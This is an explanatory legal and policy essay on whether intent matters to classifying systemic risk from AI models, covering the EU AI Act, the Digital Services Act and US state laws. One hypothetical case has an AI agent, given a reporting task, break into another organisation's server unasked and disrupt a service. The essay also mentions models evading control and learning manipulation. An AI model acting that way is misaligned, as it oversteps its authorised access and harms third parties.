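# Does systemic risk from AI models depend on intent? Developer intent, user intent and the classification of AI risks

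## The question, the parties and the degrees of intent

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, is one that can do many different kinds of task competently and that other companies can build into their products. Regulators use "systemic risk" to mean the possibility that such a model will cause harm on a very large scale. A criminal might use the model to cause that harm on purpose, but the harm might also come from a model doing something nobody asked for, or from thousands of people using the same model in good faith. Whether these cases should be classified together depends on what part intent plays, and discussions of that point tend to mix up three questions.

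Whether systemic risk depends on intent involves three questions. The first is whether intent is a condition, so that a large-scale harm falls outside "systemic risk" because nobody wanted it, or because somebody did. The second is whether intent is a useful way to sort risks, with sabotage on one list and accidents on another. The third is who pays compensation or faces punishment once the harm has happened. Answering one does little to answer the others. A legislature could consistently leave intent out of its definition of systemic risk, have its regulator write separate guidance for attacks and accidents, and still reserve prison for people who meant to do damage.

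A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a model's skill at finding security holes. The harm is the damage itself, such as a hospital losing its records. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition does not include intent, though intent can raise both probability and severity. An attacker who fails can try again, and will look for the target where the damage is worst. A risk taxonomy is an ordered set of categories for sorting risks, made for a stated use, such as deciding which tests to run before a release.

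The Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. It defines a deployer as one that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In ordinary speech, the user is whoever gives the instructions, often a deployer's employee or customer.

"Systemic risk" has two uses. In the AI Act, as the European Commission explains it, the term means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Other writers use it for one category of harm, the society-wide harms that fall outside the categories of deliberate misuse and malfunction. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, for example, lists the centralisation of power in a few companies as a systemic risk. Someone who claims that systemic risks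 are by nature unintended may be using the term in this second sense.

### Four states of mind

Criminal lawyers divide what ordinary speech calls "intent" into precise degrees. The American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a pattern for US state legislatures, and *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence. Section 2.02 of the Code defines four degrees. Suppose a provider releases a model and a hospital's network goes down as a result. The provider acts purposely if bringing the network down is its "conscious object". It acts knowingly if it is aware that the outage is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not it wants one. It acts recklessly if it consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the outage, and negligently if it should have been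 aware of such a risk but was not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation.

Only purpose, as applied to results, is about what a person is trying to achieve. The other degrees are about awareness, but awareness of a risk is not enough for recklessness, because the risk must also be unjustifiable. An AI provider that tests its model, finds some chance that it will help attackers and releases it anyway has consciously run a risk, but whether it was reckless depends on how large the chance was, what good the model does and what precautions the provider took. A competitor that never ran the tests is harder to call reckless, because it did not know what they would have shown, though it may well be negligent.

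Proof of a higher degree of intent also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so proof of purpose satisfies a requirement of knowledge, recklessness or negligence. If a statute defining an offence does not mention a state of mind, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. The Code also applies a state of mind separately to each element of an offence, namely the conduct, the circumstances around it and its result. For example, a person can purposely run a program, be reckless about whether the machine belongs to somebody else, and be negligent about the damage. For some offences the prosecution does not have to prove any of the four states of mind, notably where a legislature plainly meant liability to be absolute.

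In the Code, "intentionally" is a synonym for "purposely", and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* keeps the definition but uses the more familiar "intentionally". Purpose does not depend on the odds of success. Herring (2020), in the English textbook *Criminal Law*, discusses a man who acts in order to kill a woman but thinks his plan will probably fail. He still intends her death. By the same reasoning, a fraudster with a weak model can intend fraud as much as anyone while posing very little risk.

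### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

Elsewhere in the law, "intent" is wider. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential statement of US law on civil wrongs that the legal publisher CALI reprints in part, a person intends a consequence if they act in order to produce it or know that it is substantially certain to result. English judges reached a similar position in *Regina v Woollin* (1998), a murder case. A man had thrown his child onto a hard surface in anger, killing the child, and argued that he had not intended the death. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that intention can include a consequence the defendant did not want, if it was virtually certain and he appreciated that it was. The trial judge had used the phrase "substantial risk" in directing the jury. According to Legum's case note *R v. Woollin*, Lord Steyn objected that this phrase blurred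 the line between intention and recklessness, and therefore between murder and manslaughter.

The choice of definition matters for AI because a provider with hundreds of millions of users can be practically certain that some will use its model to write scam messages. Under the Penal Code, that is knowledge at most. Under a literal reading of the Restatement, the provider intends the scams, a conclusion that courts would probably resist and few people would accept in conversation. Reserving "intent" for purpose and calling such certainty "knowledge" is clearer.

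Philosophers have long debated the same distinction under the name of double effect, the doctrine that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when causing it as a means to the same good end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, and the other bombs a military target while foreseeing that civilians will die. Both are equally certain to cause the same number of deaths. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first bombing and permit the second. The example is difficult for a theory of blame, but the two bombings carry the same risk because the probability and severity of harm are equal.

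Careful defenders of the doctrine also don't treat "merely foreseen" as an excuse. The harm must be in proportion to the good that the agent is after, the agent must try to keep it small, and he may still be morally responsible for it. Critics add that the line between intended and merely foreseen harm is hard to draw when the harm is very close to the means. For example, a company might train a model to keep people on its app late into the night. It wants their time and would call their lost sleep a side effect, but the lost sleep is almost the same thing as the time. The encyclopedia reports no clear resolution of this "problem of closeness".

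People are also more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it, according to research by the philosopher Joshua Knobe that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto one workman to save five people seems merely to foresee his death, while someone who diverts it to spare a rare wildflower seems to intend his death, though the workman plays the same part in both plans. If the people who label AI incidents share this tendency, an "intentional" column in their records would partly measure their disapproval.

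### Motive and intended purpose

Motive is the reason a person wants a result. Somebody who breaks into a hospital's network to expose its poor security intends the break-in just as much as an extortionist does. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, describe a bank's head teller who knew that the law required a report on certain currency transactions but once deliberately filed none because the customer was "a good customer". The appeal court treated the omission as wilful despite the friendly motive.

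Intended purpose is a separate concept from intent. The AI Act defines it as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An inspector can therefore establish it from these documents, without asking what anyone at the company was thinking. The concept comes from EU product safety law, and CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* points out that it fits general-purpose systems poorly because they have no specific purpose to write down. US product law has a similar concept. The torts scholar Mark Geistfeld notes that the Restatement equates a manufacturer's "manifest intent" with the product's design.

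The Act pairs intended purpose with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Such misuse doesn't require malice. A nurse who relies on a general chatbot for a drug dose, against the chatbot's instructions, misuses it in this sense even though she means well. In most writing on AI risk, however, "misuse" on its own means deliberately using a model to do harm.

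### How a company comes to intend something

Most providers are companies, which have no minds of their own. Yet Diamantis (2016) observes in *Corporate Criminal Minds* that, for the vast majority of crimes, a corporation must "in some sense" have mental states. The usual solution is to attribute people's mental states to the company. Under the US federal principle of respondeat superior, a company is answerable for employees who act within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. At least one employee must satisfy every element of the offence, including the state of mind.

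British law long required someone much more senior, who counted as the company's "directing mind and will", which in practice meant the board or the top executives. Parliament changed this in section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as Watson Farley & Williams' *Corporate Crime* (2026) describes. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation now generally commits it too. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, which may include heads of department. At an AI company, the head of model training could well qualify. The section provides no defence for a company that took reasonable steps to prevent the offence.

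Large organisations pose a further problem because their knowledge is divided among employees. Nyquist and colleagues imagine an employee who certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor, while a colleague knows of such a conflict but does not know about the certification. The company has made a false statement even though neither employee has lied. Something similar could easily happen at an AI company where one team tests the model and another writes to the regulator.

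In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a US appeals court approved an instruction that allowed the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Courts have generally refused to combine employees' intent in the same way. A federal court in Pennsylvania wrote in 1990 that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". When prosecutors charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, the judge upheld an indictment that relied on the conduct of all its employees. But the judge later told the trial jury that it could find the company's violation wilful only if a particular employee had acted wilfully.

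Commentators disagree about how widely US courts accept even pooled knowledge. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article in the University of Chicago's law review, reports that most federal appeals circuits have adopted it. Nyquist and colleagues find it only sporadically in the case law and think it has little practical effect. They practise at the firm Covington & Burling and write with corporate defendants in mind, so they may read the cases narrowly, though they can quote many rulings to support their view on pooled intent. Prosecutors also seem to be moving towards a narrower approach. In December 2025 senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they have enough evidence to charge an individual as well.

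Some Australian judges have moved away from the search for a guilty individual. The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) concerned a company that had removed safeguards for its students, some of whom then risked large debts for courses that did them no good. According to Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, the court found this unconscionable even without evidence that the decision makers wanted the students to suffer. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) reports that two of the judges separately used reasoning consistent with her theory of Systems Intentionality, which holds that a company shows its state of mind through the systems it runs, including automated tools. On this theory, whether an employee is daydreaming or acting out of spite will often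 be irrelevant if he carries out his step of the procedure correctly.

Bant distinguishes between intending to run a system and intending its results. A company always runs a system deliberately. To decide whether it also intends the results, a court has to look at the system's features, such as its default settings and how the company responds to complaints. If the system departs from its own terms, the company can plead mistake, but it bears the burden of proof, and the plea weakens each time the same departure recurs uncorrected. The theory is new, and Bant notes that much depends on how later courts read the Australian case, which was about consumer protection. She also assumes that code "has no autonomy in decision-making". That is harder to accept for AI agents, meaning models that plan and carry out a series of actions on their own, than for the rule-based software she mostly has in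 view.

### Intended by whom, and what exactly

Whether something was intended depends on whose intent is meant and which act or outcome it concerns. The provider, the deployer and the user can each have a different state of mind about the same event. Some would add the model, though whether a model can intend anything is disputed. Each of them may intend an act without intending the harm it causes, or intend a small harm and cause an enormous one. Five invented cases illustrate these differences.

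In Case A, a criminal uses a highly capable general-purpose model to attack the networks of several hundred companies and demands money from each. The provider sells the model for ordinary office and programming work and forbids attacks in its terms of use, but its own tests before release had shown that the model could carry them out. The user intended the attacks and the extortion, while the provider was aware of the risk but intended neither.

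In Case B, a firm gives an AI agent the legitimate task of collecting published figures and writing a report on them. Some of the figures sit behind a login on another organisation's server. The agent finds a security hole, breaks in and takes them, knocking out a service that many other people depend on. Nobody at the firm or the provider had asked for this or thought of it. The firm did intend to produce the report and to let the agent work unsupervised.

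In Case C, a popular coding model tends to write one routine slightly wrong. Thousands of programmers accept the routine into thousands of programs, where it works for two years. Then, on a particular date, all the programs fail within the same hour, including those that run payments and hospital admissions. There is no attacker, and each programmer independently made a small, ordinary mistake.

In Case D, a provider builds a small, weak model solely to write messages that trick elderly people into handing over their savings, and runs the model itself. Dozens of people lose money before the police arrive. The harm is the model's intended purpose, and the provider would gladly have defrauded millions if the model had been good enough.

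In Case E, most large employers in a country buy the same model to screen job applications. The model gives low scores to people with certain gaps in their work history. Each employer rejects candidates with low scores, as it is usually free to do, and expects them to find work elsewhere. They do not, because the same model screens their applications elsewhere. Although each rejection is deliberate, no employer intends to exclude these candidates from the whole labour market.

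| Case | Who intended the act | Who intended the harm | Who intended its scale | State of mind of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Directed attack | User | User | User | Provider aware of the risk; reckless if running it was unjustifiable and a gross departure from proper conduct |
| B. Unasked break-in | No person; the model, if models can intend | No person | No person | Deployer and provider negligent at most, if they should have expected it |
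| C. Shared flaw | Provider and users intended working code; nobody intended the flaw | Nobody | Nobody | Provider perhaps negligent in testing, users in checking |
| D. Fraud model | Provider | Provider | Provider wanted more than the model could achieve | No other party involved |
| E. Same rejections everywhere | Each employer, for its own rejections | Nobody intended lasting exclusion | Nobody | Provider may know how many employers rely on the model; each employer may not |

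The entries in the last column depend on evidence about particular people, which can change while the harm stays the same. Suppose that in Case C an engineer at the provider had noticed the faulty routine a week before release, understood what it could do, and let it through to meet a deadline. The engineer would probably have been reckless, and so would the company under respondeat superior. If instead one engineer had noticed the routine and another had known about the date, a US court might pool their knowledge but would be unlikely to find intent on that basis.

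## Whether legal definitions of systemic and catastrophic risk require intent

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk without referring to what a provider or a user intends. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that trains a model to the companies that build products on it and the people who use those products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote one definition in Article 3 and added two others but did not change this one.

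### The elements of the definition

The hardest requirement to satisfy is that the risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Under the definitions that the European Commission reproduces, a capability is high-impact if it matches or exceeds those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The natural reading is that a risk is specific to such capabilities if weaker models do not pose it, or pose it to a much smaller degree. The risk of a convincing scam email probably fails this test, because models that are several years old can write one. The risk that a model will find and exploit an unknown vulnerability in hospital software may well pass. The standard rises as the best models improve, so an older model's capabilities can stop counting as high-impact even though the model can do as much harm as before.

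A risk can meet the impact element in two ways. The first is through the models' reach, meaning roughly how many people and companies depend on them. The second is through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to one of the listed interests. Read literally, the definition requires an impact on the "Union market" in both cases, which is an odd way to measure damage to fundamental rights. The wording probably reflects the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, which is the Act's main legal basis.

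The last element requires only that the risk *can* spread. One criminal using one model may therefore exploit a systemic risk, provided that many other products offer the same capability.

Under the Act, providers of some models owe extra duties, such as assessing and reducing these risks. According to *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model belongs in this group if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market because of its reach. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than a set amount of computation. The Commission can add further models after considering, for example, the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents notes that autonomy or tool use can be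 decisive. None of these criteria concerns anyone's motives, so a provider that releases a powerful model in the hope of curing diseases owes the same duties as one that releases an equally powerful model purely for profit.

### The five cases under Article 3(65)

Case A, in which a criminal attacks several hundred companies, probably involves a systemic risk. The attacks depend on what a highly capable model can do, they threaten public security, and anyone else with access to the model could repeat them. This classification does not depend on the criminal's intent. If the user had been a security tester who meant to attack a copy of one network but entered the wrong range of addresses, the same companies' systems would have gone down, and Article 3(65) would apply in the same way.

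In Case B, the AI agent breaks into a server to finish a report, though nobody asked it to break in. Article 3(65) is about risks, so an assessor has to look beyond the one broken service, which may seem too small to be systemic, and ask how often the model would do the same thing in other firms and how bad the worst of those break-ins could be. If the model is among the most capable and many companies let it work unsupervised, the risk plausibly meets every element of the definition. No human intended the harm, so intent cannot be a necessary condition.

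In Case D, by contrast, the harm is fully deliberate, but the risk is almost certainly not systemic. The fraud model is weak and does only one thing, so it is not a general-purpose model and has no high-impact capabilities. Its dozens of victims also fall far short of a significant impact on the EU market. If the provider had built the fraud on one of the most advanced models, the risk might be systemic, but only because of the different model.

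Cases C and E are harder to classify. The faulty routine in Case C spreads along the value chain as the definition describes, and it leads to failed payments and hospital admissions. But writing one routine slightly wrong is hardly a high-impact capability, since a mediocre model could have made the same mistake. On a strict reading of "specific to", the risk falls outside the definition. A broader reading would include it, because the flaw spreads when thousands of programmers accept the model's code without checking, and they do that only when the model is very good. Case E raises the same difficulty, because the hiring model reaches most large employers in a country and may shut people out of work, but a much simpler scoring program could do that too.

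A lawyer could argue Cases C and E either way on the basis of capability and reach. Showing that the mistake was innocent would not help the provider in Case C, and showing that each employer rejected candidates on purpose would not help a regulator in Case E.

### Misuse and loss of control in Recital 110

The European Commission's *Recital 110*, which explains systemic risk, supports this reading. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles. The recital's list of possible effects begins with "major accidents" and also includes disruptions of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Accidents are by definition unintended, so reading Article 3(65) to require intent would exclude the first item on the list.

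The recital later states that international approaches have drawn attention to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In misuse, a person intends harm and the model helps, whereas in a control problem people have a legitimate aim and the model departs from it, as in Case B. The recital includes both under systemic risk without ranking them.

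The two kinds of risk in the phrase do not cover all systemic risks. Cases C and E involve neither misuse nor loss of control, at least in the usual sense of a model pursuing its own ends, and they fit other parts of the recital better. The recital also mentions model reliability and fairness as influences on systemic risk. It lists harmful bias with risks to individuals, communities or societies, and events that start a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city or field of activity.

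The recital describes even dangers that usually involve a hostile user in terms of what the model makes possible. The concerns are that models may lower the barriers to entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and may help people discover and exploit vulnerabilities for cyberattacks. An assessor measuring either danger must assume that some people will want to cause harm, but does not need to know who they are.

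Treating accidents and attacks together predates the AI Act. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, cites a 2003 report on systemic risks by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which warned that technological connectedness "multiplies the channels through which accidents, diseases or malevolent actions can propagate". These risks are systemic because of the connections along which the damage travels. Carey adds that in finance, where the term has a longer history, it usually means a cascade of failures inside the system, while the AI Act also covers harm that arises when models interact with society.

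### Whether "reasonably foreseeable" requires a state of mind

One could object that the definition does contain a mental element. Article 3(65) covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, and foreseeability is closely tied to negligence, the lowest of the four degrees of culpability in the Model Penal Code. On this view, a provider need not want the harm but must have been able to foresee it.

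The foreseeability requirement in Article 3(65) resembles a negligence standard only in part. It applies to a model's effects, while a negligence rule also compares what somebody did with what a careful person would have done. The definition contains no such comparison, so a provider can take every sensible precaution and still have a model with foreseeable effects on public safety. The test also depends on what it would be reasonable to foresee, so a provider cannot escape it by never considering the effects.

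The definition does not always require foreseeability. An actual effect counts even if no one could have predicted it, and so does an impact that comes from the models' reach. Suppose that no reasonable test would have revealed the faulty routine in Case C. The harm would have been unforeseeable, but it would still be an actual effect. If the case otherwise met the definition, the provider's blameless ignorance would not exclude it.

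The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" limits speculation before any harm has occurred. Without it, a regulator could demand that providers prepare for any catastrophe somebody had imagined. The limit is still uncertain, because the definition does not specify whose foresight counts. A computer security specialist will foresee effects that an ordinary software company will not, and a provider with private test results may foresee more than either. But this uncertainty concerns knowledge, and resolving it would not require considering anyone's intent.

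### What critics find unclear

Critics of Article 3(65) mostly raise issues other than intent. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, published by the Chair AI Regulation, a research group in Grenoble, summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis. He finds the definition ambiguous because it uses "high-impact" for capabilities and "significant impact" for consequences. He identifies two possible interpretations, which differ on where the risk comes from and how far it must affect the internal market. He worries that providers will exploit this ambiguity, for instance by conceding that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic. He evaluates the list of systemic risks in the EU's code of practice by market impact, societal impact, the two combined, propagation and context, but not by intent.

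The recital on classification makes the ambiguity worse because it lists high-impact capabilities and reach as alternatives, while Article 3(65) appears to require a link to high-impact capabilities in every case. Cases C and E are easier to include under the recital.

Carey objects more fundamentally that the legislators used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their own uncertainty about what general-purpose models would do. They introduced the term late in the drafting, after ChatGPT had upset the original plan, and sorted models into two groups, whereas the rest of the Act has several levels of risk. He argues that this leaves providers to decide much of what counts as systemic risk. He also sees a gap between the Act's treatment of models and of systems. Harm may occur in a product built on a model, yet that product may escape close supervision unless it falls into one of the Act's predefined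 high-risk categories. This gap affects Case E less than Case C, because the Act lists certain uses of AI in employment as high-risk but has no separate category for coding assistants.

A provider could try to use these ambiguities to make intent relevant. In Case A, it might argue that the harm was specific to the criminal and not to the model's capabilities. The argument is weak because the recital expressly includes intentional misuse. It would be stronger if the model had added little, for example if the criminal could have carried out the same attacks with ordinary hacking tools. But the case would then fall outside the definition because of the model's small contribution, regardless of the criminal's intent.

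Some critics would like the Act to give more weight to intent. *Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, defines malicious use by the "intent to cause harm" and divides it into nine kinds, from bioweapons to state surveillance. It finds that the Act covers one kind extensively, four partly and four not directly. The last four include chemical and biological weapons, though the general duties on providers of models with systemic risk apply to some of them. The finding is a useful list of missing specific rules, but it does not show that malicious uses fall outside the definition of systemic risk. That definition triggers the general duties, which the think tank calls incidental. The think tank also explains that much of the gap is deliberate, because building bioweapons and running scams were crimes long before the AI Act.

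### Why intended purpose fits models badly

The AI Act gives the provider's intentions a formal role elsewhere, in its definitions of "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (Article 3(12) and (13)). Both definitions refer to AI *systems*. A system is typically a finished product, such as a program that reads X-rays. The provider describes what the program is for, and an inspector can then assess whether it is safe when used for that purpose and when hospital staff depart from the instructions in foreseeable ways.

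The Act treats misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no specific purpose for an inspector to start from. If the purpose is "any lawful task", almost no honest mistake counts as misuse, however dangerous. If the provider instead writes a long list of forbidden tasks, it decides for itself what counts as misuse and can lengthen the list whenever something goes wrong. The Real Instituto Elcano, which also applies the term to general-purpose models, complains that "reasonably foreseeable" misuse is open to many interpretations. It notes that OpenAI has argued in court that a user's self-harm resulted from "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

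In an article in CEE Legal Matters, Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex asked lawyers what this means for products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance thinks a provider could distinguish between designing a product for a high-risk use and merely failing to prevent that use. On her reading, most of the responsibility would then shift to the deployer, unless the provider's documents refer to the high-risk use. Regulators might answer that if a provider's terms permit a high-risk use, the provider has accepted that use as a function of the product. Some providers have responded by forbidding high-risk uses in their licences.

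Case E involves screening job applications. If the provider's licence forbids this use and an employer does it anyway, the employer may have changed the product's intended purpose. Under the Act, that can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of one. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb", because one employee with a pile of CVs might trigger them without the management knowing. The applicants would get the same scores whatever the licence allowed. The law sensibly uses intended purpose here to allocate duties between companies, but intended purpose is a poor guide to how many people the model can hurt.

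Article 3(65) refers to effects and contains neither term, so an assessor does not have to decide whether a programmer who accepted faulty code in Case C was using the model as intended.

The European Union's 2026 amendment gave intended purpose more weight in another part of the Act. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and under the accompanying recital, the provider determines that purpose. But a system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if it is used only for convenience or efficiency. The legislators evidently did not want to rely on declared purpose alone, since a provider could then avoid the high-risk category by describing a dangerous component as a convenience feature.

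### Objective, effect and purpose in the EU's prohibitions

Article 5 of the Act bans certain AI practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Despite these penalties, Article 5(1)(a) does not require intent to distort behaviour. It bans systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

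The word "effect" means that a harmful objective is not required. "Purposefully" is more awkward, since it sounds like the highest degree of intent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret it as describing the technique, which must be designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aim at doing so. Neither the provider nor the deployer has to intend harm. The Commission also extends the ban to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. For example, a system might learn to manipulate from training data that contains a lot of manipulation, or because people rated manipulative answers more highly during training.

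This reading is far from the ordinary meaning of "purposefully", and only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether it is right. The Commission does accept that the ban does not apply when a system's manipulative behaviour is merely incidental, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against significant harms that are reasonably likely to occur. Similar reasoning can take chatbots that make up facts outside the ban if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the product out of sensitive settings such as health care. In borderline cases, the Commission therefore considers the provider's precautions and not what the provider wanted.

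Case D very likely falls under this ban because the fraud model deceives people out of their savings. The Act can thus prohibit a practice and make it subject to the highest fines without treating the risk as systemic. The provider's intent to defraud satisfies the "objective, or the effect" element, but a company whose chatbot emptied people's accounts by accident could also satisfy it if the chatbot used deceptive techniques.

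The European Union took another approach in the bans it added to Article 5 in 2026, which set different tests for providers and deployers. The bans cover AI-generated sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works and the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using the system *for the purpose* of producing the material. A recital confirms that accidental generation is not covered.

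The difference makes sense because a provider can test its product on thousands of requests and change it. It is therefore fair to hold the provider responsible for problems that testing would reveal. A deployer who asks for a holiday poster and receives something obscene has had no such opportunity. The amendment also shows that EU legislators can write a purpose requirement into law when they want one, since they included one in the rule for deployers but left Article 3(65) of the same regulation without one.

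### Intentional manipulation in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also uses the term "systemic risk" but, according to Carey, never defines it. Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. At least once a year, they must assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their service. These risks include the spread of illegal content and actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and minors.

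Article 34 mentions intent only after this list, where it requires the platform to also analyse whether and how "intentional manipulation" of its service influences the risks, including through inauthentic use and automated exploitation. For example, a false rumour about polling stations might spread before an election because a foreign government pushes it with ten thousand fake accounts, or because the platform's recommendation system favours posts that make people angry. The platform must examine both causes. Manipulation affects how likely the harm is and which countermeasures will work, such as deleting the accounts or changing the recommendation system.

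Even when a legal definition does not require intent, the people who apply it can focus more on deliberate harm than on accidents. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* observes that Articles 34 and 35 do not explicitly mention disinformation. Coordinated manipulation and fake accounts appear only in the recitals, as examples. Disinformation still became a widely recognised systemic risk. The paper traces this consensus to years of research and discussion among experts.

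### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

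The developer does not have to want any of this. The comparison with human crimes is more puzzling, because those crimes have mental elements of their own. A killing is murder in California only with malice, and taking property is theft only with an intent to steal. If an AI agent moves a billion dollars out of other people's accounts, one could look only at its outward conduct and assume the usual criminal intent, or one could ask whether the agent was in some sense trying to take the money. The first reading would make the clause easier to apply, but it might also turn an ordinary accounting error into theft. The second would raise the disputed question of whether models can intend things. Case B avoids part of this difficulty because cyberattacks are listed separately. The damage threshold is more likely to be the obstacle there.

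Under SB 53, Case A may fall outside the clause on autonomous conduct if the criminal directs the attacks closely, since there would then be meaningful human involvement. It may fall inside if he gives one instruction and leaves the model to do the rest, even though his intent is the same. Case C could cause far more than a billion dollars of damage and still be excluded, because writing a faulty routine is not on the list of covered conduct. Cases D and E are also excluded, because they lack both the required scale and a listed act. California's definition is narrower than the EU's mainly because of its thresholds and its list of conduct.

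A developer's state of mind matters more when the developer tells others about risks. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The developer's honesty helps determine whether it broke that rule, but does not change whether the model was dangerous.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition of "critical harm" that drew more on criminal law. One branch covered conduct by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, if the same conduct by a human would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Another clause dealt with harm inflicted by an intervening human, including deliberate misuse such as the extortion in Case A. Such harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities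 were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The 2026 amendments brought the act closer to California's, so these clauses are better read as an example of legislative drafting than as current New York law.

### Intent as an element in Texas

By contrast, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, mostly bases its prohibitions on private companies on what the developer or deployer intended. The act regulates the use of AI through civil penalties. Section 552.055 of the codified text, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the "sole intent" that it infringe constitutional rights. Other sections forbid systems intended to encourage self-harm,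 violence or crime, and systems deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group than for others, is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate.

Texas's HB 149 determines who faces a penalty, but it doesn't define systemic risk. A developer can violate it with a system that harms one person, or cause a national disaster without violating it.

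An earlier draft, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, instead defined algorithmic discrimination as a "condition", a word that suits effects at least as well as aims. The Senate's analysis, published by the Texas Legislature, describes the final bill as combining protections, enforcement, a sandbox where companies can test new systems, and a council to support innovation and oversee compliance. An intent rule suits a legislature that wants to encourage experiments. Companies know what they are trying to do, so they can tell in advance whether they are complying, and a small developer does not need to commission a statistical study of every group its product might affect. The rule also protects the makers of general-purpose tools from responsibility for the actions of customers they do not control.

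The objections to requiring intent are considerable. Proving what a company intended is difficult, for the same reasons as in corporate crime generally, and requiring "sole intent" makes it harder. A company that built a system partly to suppress lawful protest and partly to manage traffic could say that suppression was never its only aim. The rule also leaves out recklessness. A developer that releases a product knowing it will probably harm people does not break these prohibitions unless it has the required intent. In Case E, a whole group of applicants could lose access to work without any employer wanting that.

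Such a rule may also discourage testing, since a company that never looks for harmful effects leaves less evidence of what it knew. HB 149 partly addresses this concern by giving a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing. But the defence doesn't help people harmed by effects that the law doesn't count as violations.

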